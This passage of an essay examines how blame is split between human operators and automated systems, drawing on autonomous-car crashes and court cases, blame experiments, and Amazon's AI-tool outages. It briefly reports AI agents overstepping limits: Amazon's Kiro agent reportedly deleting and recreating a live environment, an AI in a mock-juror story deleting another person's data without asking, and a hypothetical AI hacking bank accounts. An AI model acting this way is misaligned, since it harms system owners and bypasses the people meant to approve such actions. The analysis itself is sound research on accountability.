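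Uber had added the one-second pause because it worried that false alarms would make the car brake violently. It had also limited how hard the software could brake. If braking at that limit could not prevent a collision, the software would not brake hard just to make the collision less severe. Uber relied on the safety driver to handle such emergencies, but the car did not alert her when the pause began.

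The Volvo had its own emergency braking, which switched off whenever Uber's software was driving. Volvo and Uber told investigators that the two systems' radars were likely to interfere with each other. Volvo simulated the crash with its system on and no response from the driver. The simulated car avoided Herzberg in 17 of 20 variations of her movements and hit her at under 10 mph in the other three. Volvo had an interest in this result and assumed that its sensors worked perfectly, but a British test centre got broadly similar results with a real car and a dummy pushing a bicycle. After the crash, Uber moved its radars to another frequency and left Volvo's braking on.

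### What the safety driver and her employer did

While the car was moving on public roads, Vasquez spent 34% of the time looking down towards the bottom of the centre console, where she had put a phone. She looked down 23 times in the last three minutes before the crash. Her final glance down began six seconds before the impact and lasted five seconds. The NTSB concluded that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to see Herzberg and start to respond in time to prevent the crash.

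What Vasquez was looking at remains in dispute. Records from a streaming service show that her account was playing a television show throughout the trip. She told investigators that she had been using the tablet Uber had installed for reporting problems, but the tablet's data showed no such activity. Her lawyers later said she had been looking at an Uber messaging program on a work phone on her knee while the show played on her own phone on the passenger seat, according to NHPR's *Backup driver of an autonomous Uber pleads guilty to endangerment* (2023). She pleaded guilty, so no jury decided between these accounts. Reading Uber's messages would have been just as dangerous for Herzberg as watching the show, but it would have made Uber look considerably worse.

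Uber had made it more likely that a distracted safety driver would go unnoticed. Until about five months before the crash, each test car carried two employees, one to watch the road and one to record unusual events. Uber then gave both jobs to one person, partly to run more cars. It rarely reviewed video from the cameras pointed at its safety drivers, and its self-driving division had no dedicated safety manager. It still caught 18 safety drivers breaking its phone rule in less than a year. It dismissed nine and retrained the others.

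Some other safety drivers were evidently distracted too, but nobody can say how many, because Uber usually checked the video only after someone reported a problem. The NTSB called Vasquez's long distraction "a typical effect of automation complacency", meaning the inattention that sets in when a machine seldom fails. She had completed the same route 73 times. But the show started streaming a few minutes before the car reached a public road, so her attention had not simply drifted after a long, boring shift.

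Bruce Landsberg, the NTSB's vice chairman, blamed complacency at Uber as well. In a separate statement, he wrote that the company had dropped the second employee because "everything was going so well".

The board named Vasquez's failure to watch the road as the probable cause of the crash. It listed Uber's poor safety procedures and supervision as contributing factors, along with Herzberg's decision to cross there and Arizona's weak oversight of testing. The board says it does not assign blame, but readers could easily take this order as a ranking of blame. Visual Expert, a website on human perception, argues that the finding against Vasquez contradicts the board's own analysis of how badly people supervise automation. But the two are compatible, because her inattention can be the immediate cause of the crash even if Uber should have expected it and was at fault for relying on her.

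### From the pedestrian to the safety driver

Herzberg was the first person to be publicly blamed. The day after the crash, Tempe's police chief, Sylvia Moir, said it would have been "difficult to avoid this collision in any kind of mode" (Jenkins, 2018, *Police Say Uber Is Likely Not at Fault for Its Self-Driving Car*). Moir had watched the car's video and thought Herzberg had stepped out of the shadows. She added that Uber "would likely not be at fault", but did not rule out charges against the safety driver (MediaPost, *Self-Driving Uber Car Not At Fault, Say Early Police Findings*).

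The video had misled her. Investigators who visited the road at the same time of night could see much better than the video had indicated. Later in 2018, after finding the streaming records, the police called the crash "entirely avoidable", according to Insurance Journal (2019). As with Flight 447, the strongest evidence against the operator was sound and came later than one would expect from Elish's argument.

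Uber settled with members of Herzberg's family within two weeks. Fortune (2018) pointed out that this avoided a court ruling that might have set a precedent on liability. Later that year, a leaked email suggested that Uber's senior managers had received a warning. Robbie Miller, who ran the company's self-driving truck operations, had written days before the crash that cars were "routinely in accidents resulting in damage" (Fortune, 2018). The NTSB's figures are less alarming. Uber's records listed 37 earlier crashes and incidents in self-driving mode over about 18 months, and in 33 of them another vehicle had hit the test car.

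The Maricopa County prosecutor's office had worked with Uber on a safety campaign, so it passed the case to neighbouring Yavapai County to avoid a conflict of interest. In a letter in March 2019, the Yavapai County Attorney, Sheila Sullivan Polk, wrote that there was "no basis for criminal liability for the Uber corporation". Jones Day (2019) noted that her office did not explain its reasons further. Polk recommended further police investigation of Vasquez and an expert analysis of what Vasquez could have seen. The law professor Bryant Walker Smith told Wamsley that the letter "doesn't exonerate Uber" (*Uber Not Criminally Liable in Death of Woman Hit by Self-Driving Car*). Polk wrote the letter eight months before the NTSB published its findings on Uber's safety culture.

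In September 2020, prosecutors charged Vasquez with negligent homicide. In July 2023 she pleaded guilty to the lesser crime of endangerment, and a judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation. The court could reduce the conviction from a felony to a misdemeanour if she completed probation.

At the sentencing, the prosecutor, Tiffany Brady, said that Vasquez "had one job and one job only", which was to watch the road. This was not quite true, because Uber had also given her the job of the colleague it removed. But the second job did not distract her that night, since she had last touched the tablet 19 minutes before the crash. Only Vasquez faced a criminal charge, though her lawyer argued that Uber should share the blame, and that once it had put her in the car alone, a crash was "not a question of if but when".

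### The Gardena prosecution

Kevin Aziz Riad's Tesla Model S had Autopilot, Tesla's driver-assistance system, switched on when it left a motorway in Gardena, near Los Angeles, on 29 December 2019. The car went through a red light at 74 mph and hit a Honda Civic, killing Gilberto Alcazar Lopez and Maria Guadalupe Nieves-Lopez.

Los Angeles prosecutors charged Riad with two counts of vehicular manslaughter. The case, which became public in 2022, was probably the first felony prosecution in the United States of a driver using a partly automated system. The charging documents did not mention Autopilot. Riad pleaded no contest, accepting conviction without admitting guilt. He faced more than seven years in prison, but in June 2023 a judge gave him two years' probation. A court later ordered him to pay $23,000 in restitution.

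Autopilot could not stop for red lights in 2019, so Riad had no good reason to expect it to. A Tesla engineer testified that sensors had detected a hand on the steering wheel, but the car's data showed that nobody had touched the brakes in the six minutes before the crash. The car checked whether the driver was attentive by measuring force on the wheel, but a driver can rest a hand there without looking at the road.

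The prosecutors treated the crash much as they would have treated one in an ordinary car, because the person in the driving seat of a car with driver assistance is still legally its driver. It was for a civil court to decide whether Tesla had made it too easy for the driver to stop paying attention, and a Florida jury later considered a similar question.

### How a jury divided the fault for the Key Largo crash

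On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving his Model S through Key Largo with Autopilot on when he dropped his phone. He bent down to look for it, and the car went through an intersection at about 62 mph. It hit a parked SUV, which struck the couple standing beside it. Naibel Benavides Leon, who was 22, died, and her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo, was badly hurt.

Angulo and Benavides Leon's family settled with McGee and took Tesla to trial in federal court in Miami. In August 2025, the jury found McGee 67% responsible and Tesla 33%. This division of fault for one harm by percentage is called apportionment. Florida law generally makes each party pay only for its own percentage, so Tesla owed 33% of what the jury decided the harm was worth.

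| | Jury's full award | Tesla's 33% |
|---|---|---|
| Benavides Leon's family | $59 million | $19.5 million |
| Dillon Angulo | $70 million | $23.1 million |
| Total compensation | $129 million | $42.6 million |

The other $86.4 million was McGee's share. Because he had already settled, the verdict did not require him to pay it, and the plaintiffs could not collect it from Tesla. The jury also held Tesla alone liable for $200 million in punitive damages, which are meant to punish a defendant and deter others. That brought Tesla's total to about $243 million. Some early reports gave the verdict as $329 million because they included McGee's share.

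Blaming the driver therefore saved Tesla $86.4 million in compensation. It would have saved nothing under the EU's new directive on defective products, which rules out such reductions, though an EU court would be very unlikely to award sums this large. Tesla had turned down an offer to settle for $60 million before the trial, according to Electrek (2026).

Marquette University Law School's *Jury Awards $242 Million in First Verdict Against Tesla* (2025) suggests that Tesla's "blame the driver" strategy may no longer work with juries. The strategy partly worked in this case, since the jury put two-thirds of the fault on McGee, but the jurors did not think that McGee's fault excused Tesla's. This was also only one jury's verdict, and in 2023 two California juries had found for Tesla in lawsuits over Autopilot crashes, one of them fatal.

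### The appeal in Benavides v. Tesla

Tesla asked the trial judge, Beth Bloom, to overturn the verdict. She refused in February 2026, ruling that the evidence "more than supports" it, Insurance Journal reported. Tesla appealed to the Eleventh Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Florida (No. 26-10858). In July 2026, business groups and a legal foundation filed briefs urging the court to reverse the judgment.

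Tesla's best argument on fault is that McGee was driving. He had his foot on the accelerator, which overrode the car's control of its speed, and he knew he was supposed to watch the road. The *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026), which the Chamber filed with three other business groups, states that no car on the market in 2019 would have prevented the crash. Florida law judges a product by the technology available when the manufacturer made it.

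The plaintiffs argued that the car was defective because it lacked three features: a block on using Autopilot on roads like this one, a camera to check that the driver was watching the road, and automatic braking for obstacles outside the car's lane. The Chamber replies that none of these was standard in 2019, and that a car that brakes for objects outside its lane may also brake for no reason and cause a crash behind it.

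This is a good answer on the braking, but a weaker one on the other two features. The plaintiffs could argue that a block on Autopilot might have prevented the crash without having to stop the car at the last moment, because McGee would have been less willing to take his eyes off the road without Autopilot. He testified that he had expected the car to brake if something was in the way. Tesla can reply that people also reach for dropped phones in cars with no automation. The jury heard the evidence and had to decide which was more likely.

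The plaintiffs can also argue that Tesla should have foreseen this kind of misuse. In 2017, after investigating a fatal Autopilot crash in Williston, Florida, the NTSB recommended that Tesla and five other manufacturers find better ways to detect inattentive drivers and alert them. McGee crashed less than two years later. In December 2023, Tesla recalled about two million cars in the United States to strengthen Autopilot's checks on drivers, which the federal road-safety regulator had found might not be enough to prevent misuse.

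The $200 million in punitive damages looks more vulnerable on appeal than the finding of fault. In February 2025, a Florida appeals court ruled that the family of Jeremy Banner, who died in another Autopilot crash, could not seek punitive damages from Tesla. Federal judges applying Florida law usually follow such rulings. Tesla (2025) also argued that Florida law caps punitive damages at three times the compensation awarded against it, and that the US Constitution limits them in this case to the amount of that compensation. If the rest of the verdict stood, the first limit would reduce Tesla's total bill to about $170 million and the second to about $85 million.

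Washington Legal Foundation's *WLF Asks Eleventh Circuit to Reverse Punitive Damages Award Against Tesla* (2026) adds that a punitive award makes no sense when the jury "found the driver primarily responsible". But punitive damages depend on how badly a defendant behaved, and a company can behave very badly while causing only a small part of the harm. If a brewery knowingly sold contaminated beer to a man who then drove home drunk and crashed, he might be mostly to blame for the crash, but the brewery would still deserve punishment for selling the beer. The harder question is whether Tesla's conduct was bad enough, and the Banner ruling helps Tesla on that point.

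### The UK's Automated Vehicles Act

American courts decide after each crash how much to blame the person in the driving seat. The UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 settles part of the question in advance. When an authorised car is driving itself, the person in the seat, whom the Act calls the "user-in-charge", cannot commit an offence through the way it drives.

Suppose Omar is reading a novel in such a car on the motorway when it swerves and kills a motorcyclist. Prosecutors could not charge him with causing death by dangerous driving. A regulator could fine the company that obtained the car's authorisation, order it to make changes or suspend the authorisation. The motorcyclist's family would claim from the car's insurer under a 2018 law, and the insurer could then try to recover the money from the manufacturer. Omar would still have to insure the car and keep it roadworthy.

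The immunity ends after a "transition demand", the Act's term for the car's warning to take over. Once the time the car gives Omar runs out, he is legally the driver again. The Act requires the car to give him enough time to prepare, and to be able to deal safely with the situation if he fails to respond. Whether these rules protect him will depend on how much time regulators consider enough, and the research on pilots suggests they should allow plenty.

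The Act would not have helped any of the American drivers. To be authorised, a car must be able to drive itself safely without anyone watching the road, and neither Autopilot nor Uber's test car could. A British court would have treated Riad and McGee as ordinary drivers. So the Act protects operators from blame only once the technology leaves them little to do. It does less for people who must supervise less capable systems, and they are the most at risk of becoming moral crumple zones. However, the Act also makes it an offence to market a car as self-driving without authorisation, which might leave fewer drivers with false expectations.

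The Act may also leave nobody to convict for the motorcyclist's death if Omar is immune and the company followed the rules. Companies and some of their managers can commit a crime by withholding safety information from regulators or giving them false information, with heavier penalties if somebody dies, but an honest mistake in the software would not count. The motorcyclist's family would still be well protected if they wanted compensation.

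The Act became law on 20 May 2024, but the government needs to make detailed regulations before it can authorise cars under the full scheme. In June 2025 it set a target of putting the whole Act into effect in the second half of 2027. It also brought forward pilots of self-driving taxis and small bus services to spring 2026. The immunity has therefore not yet been tested on anyone like Omar.

### Individuals in criminal court, a company in civil court

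In Tempe and Gardena, prosecutors obtained convictions of the people in the driving seats and did not charge the companies. In Key Largo, a civil jury made the company pay damages. One reason for the difference is that civil courts can divide fault, for example by finding a driver 67% responsible for a death, and criminal courts generally cannot. Criminal cases also require stronger proof, and it is easier to prove that one person was looking at a phone than that a company was reckless. Civil plaintiffs also have good reason to pursue whoever can afford to pay them.

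Criminal courts can convict companies as well as individuals. A French court convicted Air France and Airbus, though the conviction is under appeal. Prosecutors in Arizona could have charged Uber but chose not to.

Financial and criminal penalties are also hard to compare. Uber and Tesla could treat even a large payment as a business expense, whereas Vasquez faced a homicide charge for almost three years and ended up with a felony conviction. But neither she nor Riad went to prison, and the judges may have taken the automation into account without saying so.

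These cases are a poor test of Elish's argument because all three operators were distracted. Each could probably have prevented the crash by watching the road, so none was clearly a moral crumple zone. Vasquez comes closest, since Uber put her alone in a job that people are known to do badly and barely supervised her. A better test would be an attentive driver who had half a second to react. Such drivers may seldom appear in court, because prosecutors have little reason to charge them and companies have strong reasons to settle. If so, the public record overrepresents distracted drivers and is a poor guide to how often blameless ones lose their jobs or licences.

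The Key Largo verdict shows that jurors can blame a careless driver and still find fault with the company that designed his car. But jurors do not have to explain their percentages, so nobody outside the jury room knows why they assigned Tesla 33% of the fault instead of 10% or 50%, and another jury might have chosen either.

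## Whether people blame the human more than the machine in experiments

If moral crumple zones reflect a general tendency in how people assign blame, people should blame an operator more than her control over a failure warrants, even when they know exactly what she and the machine did. Real crashes are a poor test of this because no two are alike. In an experiment, researchers can keep the story the same and change only whether a person or a machine fills a particular role.

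No experiment can measure how much blame a given amount of control warrants, but two comparisons come close. One compares the blame people assign to a human and a machine that make the same mistake. The other compares the blame they assign to a human working with a machine and a human doing the same job with another person.

### Cars with two drivers

Awad and Levine (2020), in *Drivers Are Blamed More Than Their Automated Cars When Both Make Mistakes*, asked Americans about hypothetical crashes in which a car kills a pedestrian. Each car had a main driver and a back-up driver, whose job was to correct the main driver's mistakes, and either could be a human or a machine. A machine with a human back-up resembles a Tesla on Autopilot. Participants rated from 0 to 100 how much each driver was to blame for the death and how much each had caused it. Awad and Levine combined the two ratings, so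 the results do not separate blame from causation.

In one story, the main driver is safely on course and the back-up driver wrongly swerves into a pedestrian. People blamed the driver who swerved, and they blamed a machine almost as much as a human. In the first study, the average blame rating was 87 for a human who swerved and 84 for a machine, according to an earlier version of the paper, Awad, Levine and colleagues' *Blaming humans in autonomous vehicle accidents* (2018).

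In the other story, the main driver heads for a pedestrian and the back-up driver fails to step in, so both make a mistake. These are the ratings from the first study, which had 786 participants:

| Main driver | Back-up driver | Rating of main driver | Rating of back-up driver |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human | Human | 74 | 74 |
| Human | Machine | 78 | 53 |
| Machine | Human | 57 | 73 |
| Machine | Machine | 68 | 69 |

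People blamed the human more than the machine in both cars that paired the two. They blamed the machine less when it shared the car with a person, but that blame did not shift to the human. People blamed a human about as much with a machine partner as with a human one.

A second study gives Elish's argument more support. Participants gave a blame rating of 76 to a person who hit the pedestrian while driving an ordinary car alone, and 70 to a person who was only supervising a machine. If supervising a car gives less control than driving it, 70 looks too high. However, the supervisor in the story could have swerved and did not, so perhaps the difference in control was small. Participants even gave 33 to the occupant of a fully automated car, who was not driving. Some of that may reflect a reluctance to use the bottom of the scale, since they also gave 36 to the industry side when a human hit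 someone in an ordinary car.

Participants considered the human and machine drivers about equally competent, so competence does not explain why they blamed the machine less. Awad and Levine do not settle on an explanation.

The gap was about 17 points in these two studies. It fell to 11 when the researchers presented the crashes as realistic newspaper articles, and to under 3 when they repeated that test with a representative sample of 2,000 Americans. People in 33 of 40 demographic groups still blamed the human more on average. The tendency therefore seems widespread but very slight among the general public.

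### Sharing responsibility with a colleague or an AI

In the car studies, people rated the human and the machine separately. Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-human teams*, instead had people divide responsibility between two parties. They ran four online studies with 1,801 participants in total. Each participant read about a bank employee who processed loans with either a colleague or an AI system. An audit then found that the team had made a mistake, such as discriminating against applicants or lending people more than they could repay. Participants were not told which team member was at fault.

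Participants moved a slider between the two team members. In the table, 100 means the employee was entirely responsible. The effect size is the difference between the two averages divided by the typical spread of the answers. By convention, 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large.

| Study | Participants | Employee in the story | Share with AI partner | Share with human partner | Effect size |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
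| 1 | 302 | The participant | 48 | 41 | 0.24 |
| 2, serious harm | 602 in both parts | Someone else | About 65 | 51 | 0.71 |
| 2, minor harm | | Someone else | 65 | 54 | 0.60 |
| 3 | 296 | The participant | 59 | 48 | 0.52 |
| 4 | 601 in both parts | The participant | 56 | 45 | 0.46 |
| 4 | | Someone else | 64 | 55 | 0.40 |

The human's share of the blame was higher with an AI partner than with a human colleague every time, whether the mistake was falsifying a client's finances or putting the wrong number on a file. In the first study, people still took slightly less than half of the responsibility themselves and blamed the AI more.

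Nyilasy and colleagues tested three explanations. One was that working with an AI threatens people's self-worth, so they claim mistakes in order to feel important. But people with an AI partner felt no more threatened, and those who felt more threatened took less responsibility. Another was that people see less of a mind in an AI, which they did, but this did not predict how they divided responsibility.

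Only autonomy held up as an explanation. Participants thought the human had been freer than the AI to decide how to act, and this statistically accounted for about 5 of the 12 points by which the human's share rose in the second study. However, participants rated autonomy after assigning responsibility, and on similar sliders. This weakens the evidence, because some may have adjusted their view of the AI's freedom to match the answer they had just given.

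If autonomy is the right explanation, the result is less unfair to the human than it first appears. Participants could reasonably guess that the employee was able to overrule the software and hold her more responsible for that reason, though Nyilasy and colleagues consider an even split correct because nothing in the story incriminated either party. A strict test of the crumple-zone claim would need to hold participants' views about control fixed, which this experiment did not do. The other 7 points are better evidence for the claim, though a few short questions about autonomy probably don't capture everything people believe about who was in charge.

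The slider also gives participants no way to blame the bank or the company that built the AI. Someone who thinks that software cannot be responsible for anything therefore has to give the whole 100 to the employee, even if he thinks she did nothing wrong. Answers varied more when the partner was an AI, as one would expect if some people reasoned this way.

This way of asking also makes the bank studies look more different from the car studies than they are. In the car where a human failed to correct a machine, the human's rating was 73 and the machine's was 57, so the human had 56% of the total. With two human drivers, the back-up driver had 50%. On a slider, this would have looked like a six-point rise in the human's responsibility, although people did not blame the back-up driver any more when the other driver was a machine.

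### When people blame the machine more

Other studies have found that people blame machines more than humans. *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (Carro and Lagnado, 2026) lists several, including two on self-driving vehicles (Franklin et al., 2021; Mei et al., 2025). In a 2015 study by Malle and colleagues, people blamed a robot more than a human for refusing to make the utilitarian choice in a moral dilemma. But another study found that people blamed humans and machines similarly in health care, and one set on a farm found that they blamed a robot less than a human who made the same decision.

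Carro and Lagnado's own experiments help explain the disagreement. In their basic story, a user asks an AI to make money, and the AI decides to hack into bank accounts to do it. Fifty participants rated the AI's blame at 78 out of 100 and the user's at 45. In a second experiment, participants who read a version in which the user told the AI to hack the accounts rated the user's blame at 87 and the AI's at 47. People mostly blamed whoever had chosen the harmful method, even when the other carried it out.

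Then the researchers swapped the roles, so that an AI asked a human to make money and the human chose to hack the accounts. The human scored 94, compared with 74 for an AI that had made the same choice.

Whether people blame the machine more depends on whom it is compared with. In the same story, people blamed the AI more than the user who had given it an innocent task, but less than they would have blamed a human in the AI's place. The second comparison is closer to the crumple-zone claim because it holds the action fixed. But it does not quite hold control fixed, since people may assume that a human can refuse an order more easily than software can.

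Blame also depends on whether one party or both made a mistake. In the car studies, when only one had erred, people treated it the same whether it was the human or the machine. When a human had also erred, they were more lenient towards the machine. Most of the operators in debates about crumple zones did make some mistake, so a study in which only the machine errs is weak evidence of how people judge those operators.

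The results also depend on how a study treats the machine's maker. Awad and Levine asked some participants about the car and others about the company that made it, and combined the answers. A high rating for "the machine" may therefore reflect anger at the manufacturer. When Carro and Lagnado added a developer who had skipped safety tests to the bank-hacking story, people blamed the user less, but their view of the AI hardly changed.

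The user's blame rating even fell from 50 to 28 when the researchers described the AI as two parts, a language model that planned the hacking and a tool that carried it out. The user had done exactly the same thing in both cases, and participants did not have to divide a fixed total of blame. This makes it hard to treat such ratings as settled moral judgements. It also suggests that readers may blame an operator more when a news story mentions only her and "the AI" than when it explains who built what.

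### How responsible overseers feel

The bank studies asked some participants to imagine themselves in the team, whereas *Don't blame me* (Faas, Uth and colleagues, 2026) had participants make decisions themselves. Its 274 participants watched ten videos of a self-flying delivery drone. In each video, the drone got into trouble and handed over control, and the participant had up to seven seconds to choose from six actions. A simulated AI greyed out actions it classed as unsafe, leaving six, four, two or one available, depending on the participant's group.

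The correct action was available in each of the first nine flights, but on the tenth, every action led to a crash. Participants then rated how responsible they, the AI and its developer were.

People with a single option felt less responsible than the others, but those with two options felt about as responsible as those with six. Ratings of the developer's responsibility did not change significantly with the number of options, and ratings of the AI's responsibility differed only between the groups with one option and six.

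The study measured how overseers judge themselves, so it cannot show whether other people would blame them. It does suggest that people notice when they have no choice. More worryingly, a little choice was enough to make them feel responsible, even though nobody could have saved the last drone. Faas and colleagues warn designers against offering "pseudo-choices", which leave a person formally in charge but unable to prevent harm. However, the groups with more options had also made more wrong decisions during the first nine flights, and they may have felt more responsible partly because they remembered those crashes.

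### A deleted database and 199 mock jurors

No experiment published in 2025 or 2026 appears to have asked people to divide blame between a software engineer and an AI agent that broke something using the engineer's credentials. Ververs, Dadkhah and Prechelt (2026) surveyed developers for *How developers split roles among them and a coding agent* and found that accountability still rested firmly with humans. But this is the profession's general view of its own duties, and people who hold it can still excuse a particular engineer.

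The closest experiment is in *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?*, where 199 Americans acted as mock jurors. In one of its four stories, the owner of an online electronics shop shares a server with his neighbour, who runs a restaurant. The neighbour gives an AI the server's password and asks it to fix his slow website. The AI finds the server full and deletes old data without asking, most of it the shop's. The shop owner, who had ignored two emails recommending free backups, loses $100,000.

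Jurors first divided the fault among the shop owner, the neighbour, the company behind the AI and the AI itself. They assigned some of the fault to the AI in 37% of responses to this story. One juror gave the AI 65% because it had deleted the data "without checking with anyone first".

The researchers then explained that an AI cannot legally be at fault, and asked jurors to divide the fault again. Jurors did this differently, even when their first answers had been the same. For example, three jurors who had read another of the stories, about a leaked manuscript, had all first assigned 10% of the fault to the victim, 40% to the company, 35% to the user and 15% to the AI.

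- One gave the AI's whole share to the company, which went up to 55%.
- Another kept the proportions between the other three roughly the same, giving 12% to the victim, 47% to the company and 41% to the user.
- The third gave 25% to the victim, 30% to the company and 45% to the user. The company ended up with less fault than before, although its AI no longer had a share.

Across all four stories, jurors had blamed the AI in 97 responses. In about half of these, the user's share rose noticeably once the AI was excluded, mostly because jurors kept the proportions among the remaining parties similar. The user's share rose noticeably more than this would explain in only 16 of the 95 responses where the researchers could make the comparison. Most of these jurors were not singling out the user, though a user whose share rises from 35% to 41% still has more to pay.

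On average, jurors assigned the shop owner 41% of the fault for the loss of his own data. He had set up the server and promised to manage it, and backups would have been easy. Jurors seem to have taken such facts into account. The researchers asked them whether each party should have prevented the harm and whether it could have. When one party met more of these two conditions than another, it got at least as much fault in 84% of comparisons. Dividing the shares at random would have produced this result about 58% of the time.

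That is some evidence against a strong bias towards blaming whoever is nearest. When a story states who could have prevented the harm, people use that information. Operators may be blamed more when early accounts obscure it, as at Three Mile Island. Jurors might also blame an engineer more than the restaurant owner, who had no technical skills, because they would expect an engineer to know what a password allows an agent to do.

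### Predicting juries and employers

Awad and Levine expected juries to be too lenient with carmakers when driver and car both made mistakes. The Key Largo jury put 33% of the fault on Tesla, which only partly fits that prediction, and one verdict cannot settle whether it was right. The case does show how a trial differs from an experiment in which participants read a paragraph about a crash, because the jurors heard evidence about what the manufacturer knew.

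The facts of an invented story are also settled in advance. Participants knew that the back-up driver had done nothing, whereas lawyers in the Tempe case disagreed about which screen the safety driver had been looking at. The mock jurors also answered alone, without the discussion that real jurors have before they decide. Awad and Levine acknowledge that emotional details and opinion pieces may change how people react to a real crash. But they note that invented scenarios seem to be less misleading about how people judge others than about how people would act themselves.

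The mock-juror study found little evidence that jurors adjust percentages of fault to get a victim compensated. In some American states, a victim who is 50% at fault gets nothing, so a sympathetic juror has a reason to write 49%. The researchers taught some participants a rule with such a threshold and showed them how much money would change hands. Only 10 of 258 responses then crossed the threshold, compared with 3 of 131 among participants who had learned rules without one. One juror lowered the shop owner's fault from 50% to 49% and gave the same reasons as before. Such cases were rare, but they suggest that making juries explain their percentages would not always reveal why they chose them.

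Ratings are probably a worse guide to how employers behave. Participants in the bank studies lost nothing by calling an imaginary colleague responsible, and Nyilasy and colleagues acknowledge that they did not measure what people would do next, such as reporting an error or accepting a punishment. In the survey of managers mentioned earlier, calling an AI an "employee" reduced the accountability of individual people, so wording can at least influence managers. But managers also have their own interests. A manager whose company sells the AI tool that failed can protect its sales by blaming user error, though she may prefer to blame the tool if the engineer is skilled and hard to replace.

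## Who was blamed when AI agents broke cloud services

Amazon uses Kiro and also sells it, so it had a commercial reason to care how people explained the December 2025 outage. GeekWire pointed out when the story broke that reports that AI tools cause outages are particularly unwelcome to a company that sells those tools to its cloud customers. Amazon's explanation may still be right, but it is worth comparing with what Amazon changed afterwards and how other companies explained similar failures.

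### Two accounts of the Kiro outage

The outage happened in mid-December, but the Financial Times did not report Kiro's part in it until 19 February 2026. Four unnamed people familiar with the matter told the newspaper that Kiro had decided to "delete and recreate the environment", which caused the 13-hour outage. A senior AWS employee told the newspaper that this outage and an earlier one were "small but entirely foreseeable", and that engineers had let the agent work without human intervention.

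Most of the later coverage repeats this report, so a dozen articles can all depend on the same four people. Reuters, however, got an Amazon spokesperson to confirm that a cost-management feature had failed in December.

Amazon had already told the Financial Times that the cause was "user error, not AI error", and the next day it published a rebuttal. Amazon blamed a "misconfigured role", which had disrupted one service, AWS Cost Explorer, in one of its 39 regions. It had received no customer inquiries about this, and said the same thing could have happened with any developer tool or a command typed by hand. It had since added safeguards, including requiring a second person to check before anyone gets access to live systems.

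Neither side disputes that Cost Explorer failed while engineers were using Kiro. Amazon called Kiro's use at the time a "coincidence", according to Engadget's *13-hour AWS outage reportedly caused by Amazon's own AI tools*. Only the newspaper's sources say that Kiro deleted the environment and that the outage lasted 13 hours. In its rebuttal, Amazon called the interruption "brief" without saying how long it lasted. TechTarget's *AWS Kiro 'user error' reflects common AI coding review gap* notes that the rebuttal neither confirms nor denies the deletion. Only Amazon says that the role was misconfigured and that this caused the outage.

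The accounts of the earlier outage differ mainly over which part of Amazon it affected. Amazon called the claim that this second event had affected AWS, its cloud business, "entirely false", but a spokesperson then told GeekWire that the event had taken place elsewhere in the company.

### Who misconfigured the role

A "misconfigured role" is a role with the wrong permissions, and Amazon has not said who set them. "User error" suggests that the engineer made the mistake, which would be fair if she had chosen the permissions herself but not if she had used a role that another team had defined. Amazon also said that she had "broader permissions than expected", so somebody evidently thought the role allowed less than it did, and she may have thought so too.

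Amazon also defended Kiro by telling CRN, for *AWS Outage Was ‘Not AI’ Caused Via Kiro Coding Tool, Amazon Confirms*, that the tool "puts developers in control" and by default "requests authorization before taking any action". If so, somebody either approved the deletion or had turned the requests off. But according to Kiro's documentation, only the command-line version requests approval for most actions by default. The documentation may have changed since December, and Amazon hasn't said which version its engineers were using, so nobody outside the company can tell whether the engineer had turned off the approval requests or was using a version that didn't make them by default.

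The claim that any tool could have caused the same outage is true as far as permissions go, since an engineer with that role could have deleted the environment by hand. But few engineers would respond to a minor bug by deleting a live service. If agents do so more often than people, a role that has been too broad for years without causing trouble becomes dangerous once an agent starts using it. Amazon's statement addresses only the role that made the deletion possible, not the agent's choice, which caused the deletion if the newspaper's sources are right.

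Mandatory peer review is a sensible fix for the fault Amazon describes, because a second person could catch a human's mistake as well as an agent's. Adding it also implies that one engineer could previously access a live service without anyone else checking. Kyler Middleton, a software engineer at the healthcare company Veradigm, told TechTarget that engineers generally shouldn't be able to run commands in production, with or without AI. Orosz held the engineer responsible for setting no guardrails, but an individual engineer cannot make peer review mandatory at Amazon.

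Managers had also encouraged engineers to use the tool. Amazon set a goal of 80% weekly use and tracked adoption closely, according to Engadget. A usage target doesn't excuse careless permissions, so the security blog flyingpenguin's *AWS in Panic Mode to Coverup AI Caused Outage* goes too far in calling the "user error" label absurd on these grounds. But the target does make Amazon partly responsible for the risk.

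AWS wrote an internal report on the cause but never released it, according to TechRadar's *Recent AWS issues blamed on AI tools*. In its public statement, Amazon does not mention what happened to the engineer.

### The outages on Amazon's shopping site

In early March 2026, Amazon's retail website had four high-severity incidents in one week. During the worst, on 5 March, shoppers could not check out, see prices or open their accounts for about six hours, according to *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026). More than 22,000 people reported problems to the tracking site Downdetector. Amazon said at the time that the cause was "a software code deployment".

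The following Tuesday, Dave Treadwell, the senior vice president in charge of the site's technology, reviewed the failures at a weekly meeting. The Financial Times obtained a briefing note for the meeting. According to *‘Proceed with caution’* (Rogelberg, 2026), the note described a "trend of incidents" with a "high blast radius", meaning that each had affected many systems or customers, and listed "Gen-AI assisted changes" as one of the factors.

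Somebody deleted that reference before the meeting. Roytburg attributes this detail to the Financial Times, which saw both versions, while Nolan (2026), in *An AI agent destroyed this coder's entire database*, attributes it to CNBC. Somebody may have deleted the reference because it was wrong, though the deletion looks suspicious. Amazon says that only one of the incidents reviewed at the meeting involved AI tools. According to Roytburg, the note described a pattern going back to the third quarter of the previous year. Amazon's statement and the note could both be true, because the incidents reviewed at the meeting all came from about a week.

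In its own account, published on 11 March, Amazon says an engineer followed inaccurate advice that an AI tool had inferred from an outdated internal wiki. Roytburg quotes the sentence with "an agent" where Amazon's page has "an AI tool". In both versions a person acted on the AI's advice, whereas Kiro reportedly made the changes itself. Amazon also says that none of the incidents involved AI-written code. It does not say which incident the bad advice contributed to, so it may not have been the six-hour outage.

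Amazon concludes that the cause was "unrelated to AI", which is hard to reconcile with its own description. If a colleague had read the same old wiki page and given the engineer the same wrong instructions, any decent inquiry would count that advice among the causes, even if the engineer should have checked it. It would also examine why nobody had updated the page.

But Amazon then accepts some fault, writing that "our systems allowed" a user error to have a "broader impact than it should have". This is much closer to its explanation of the 2017 S3 outage, which focused on the tool that let a typing mistake do so much damage. The engineer still looks at fault, though less so than in the statement about Kiro.

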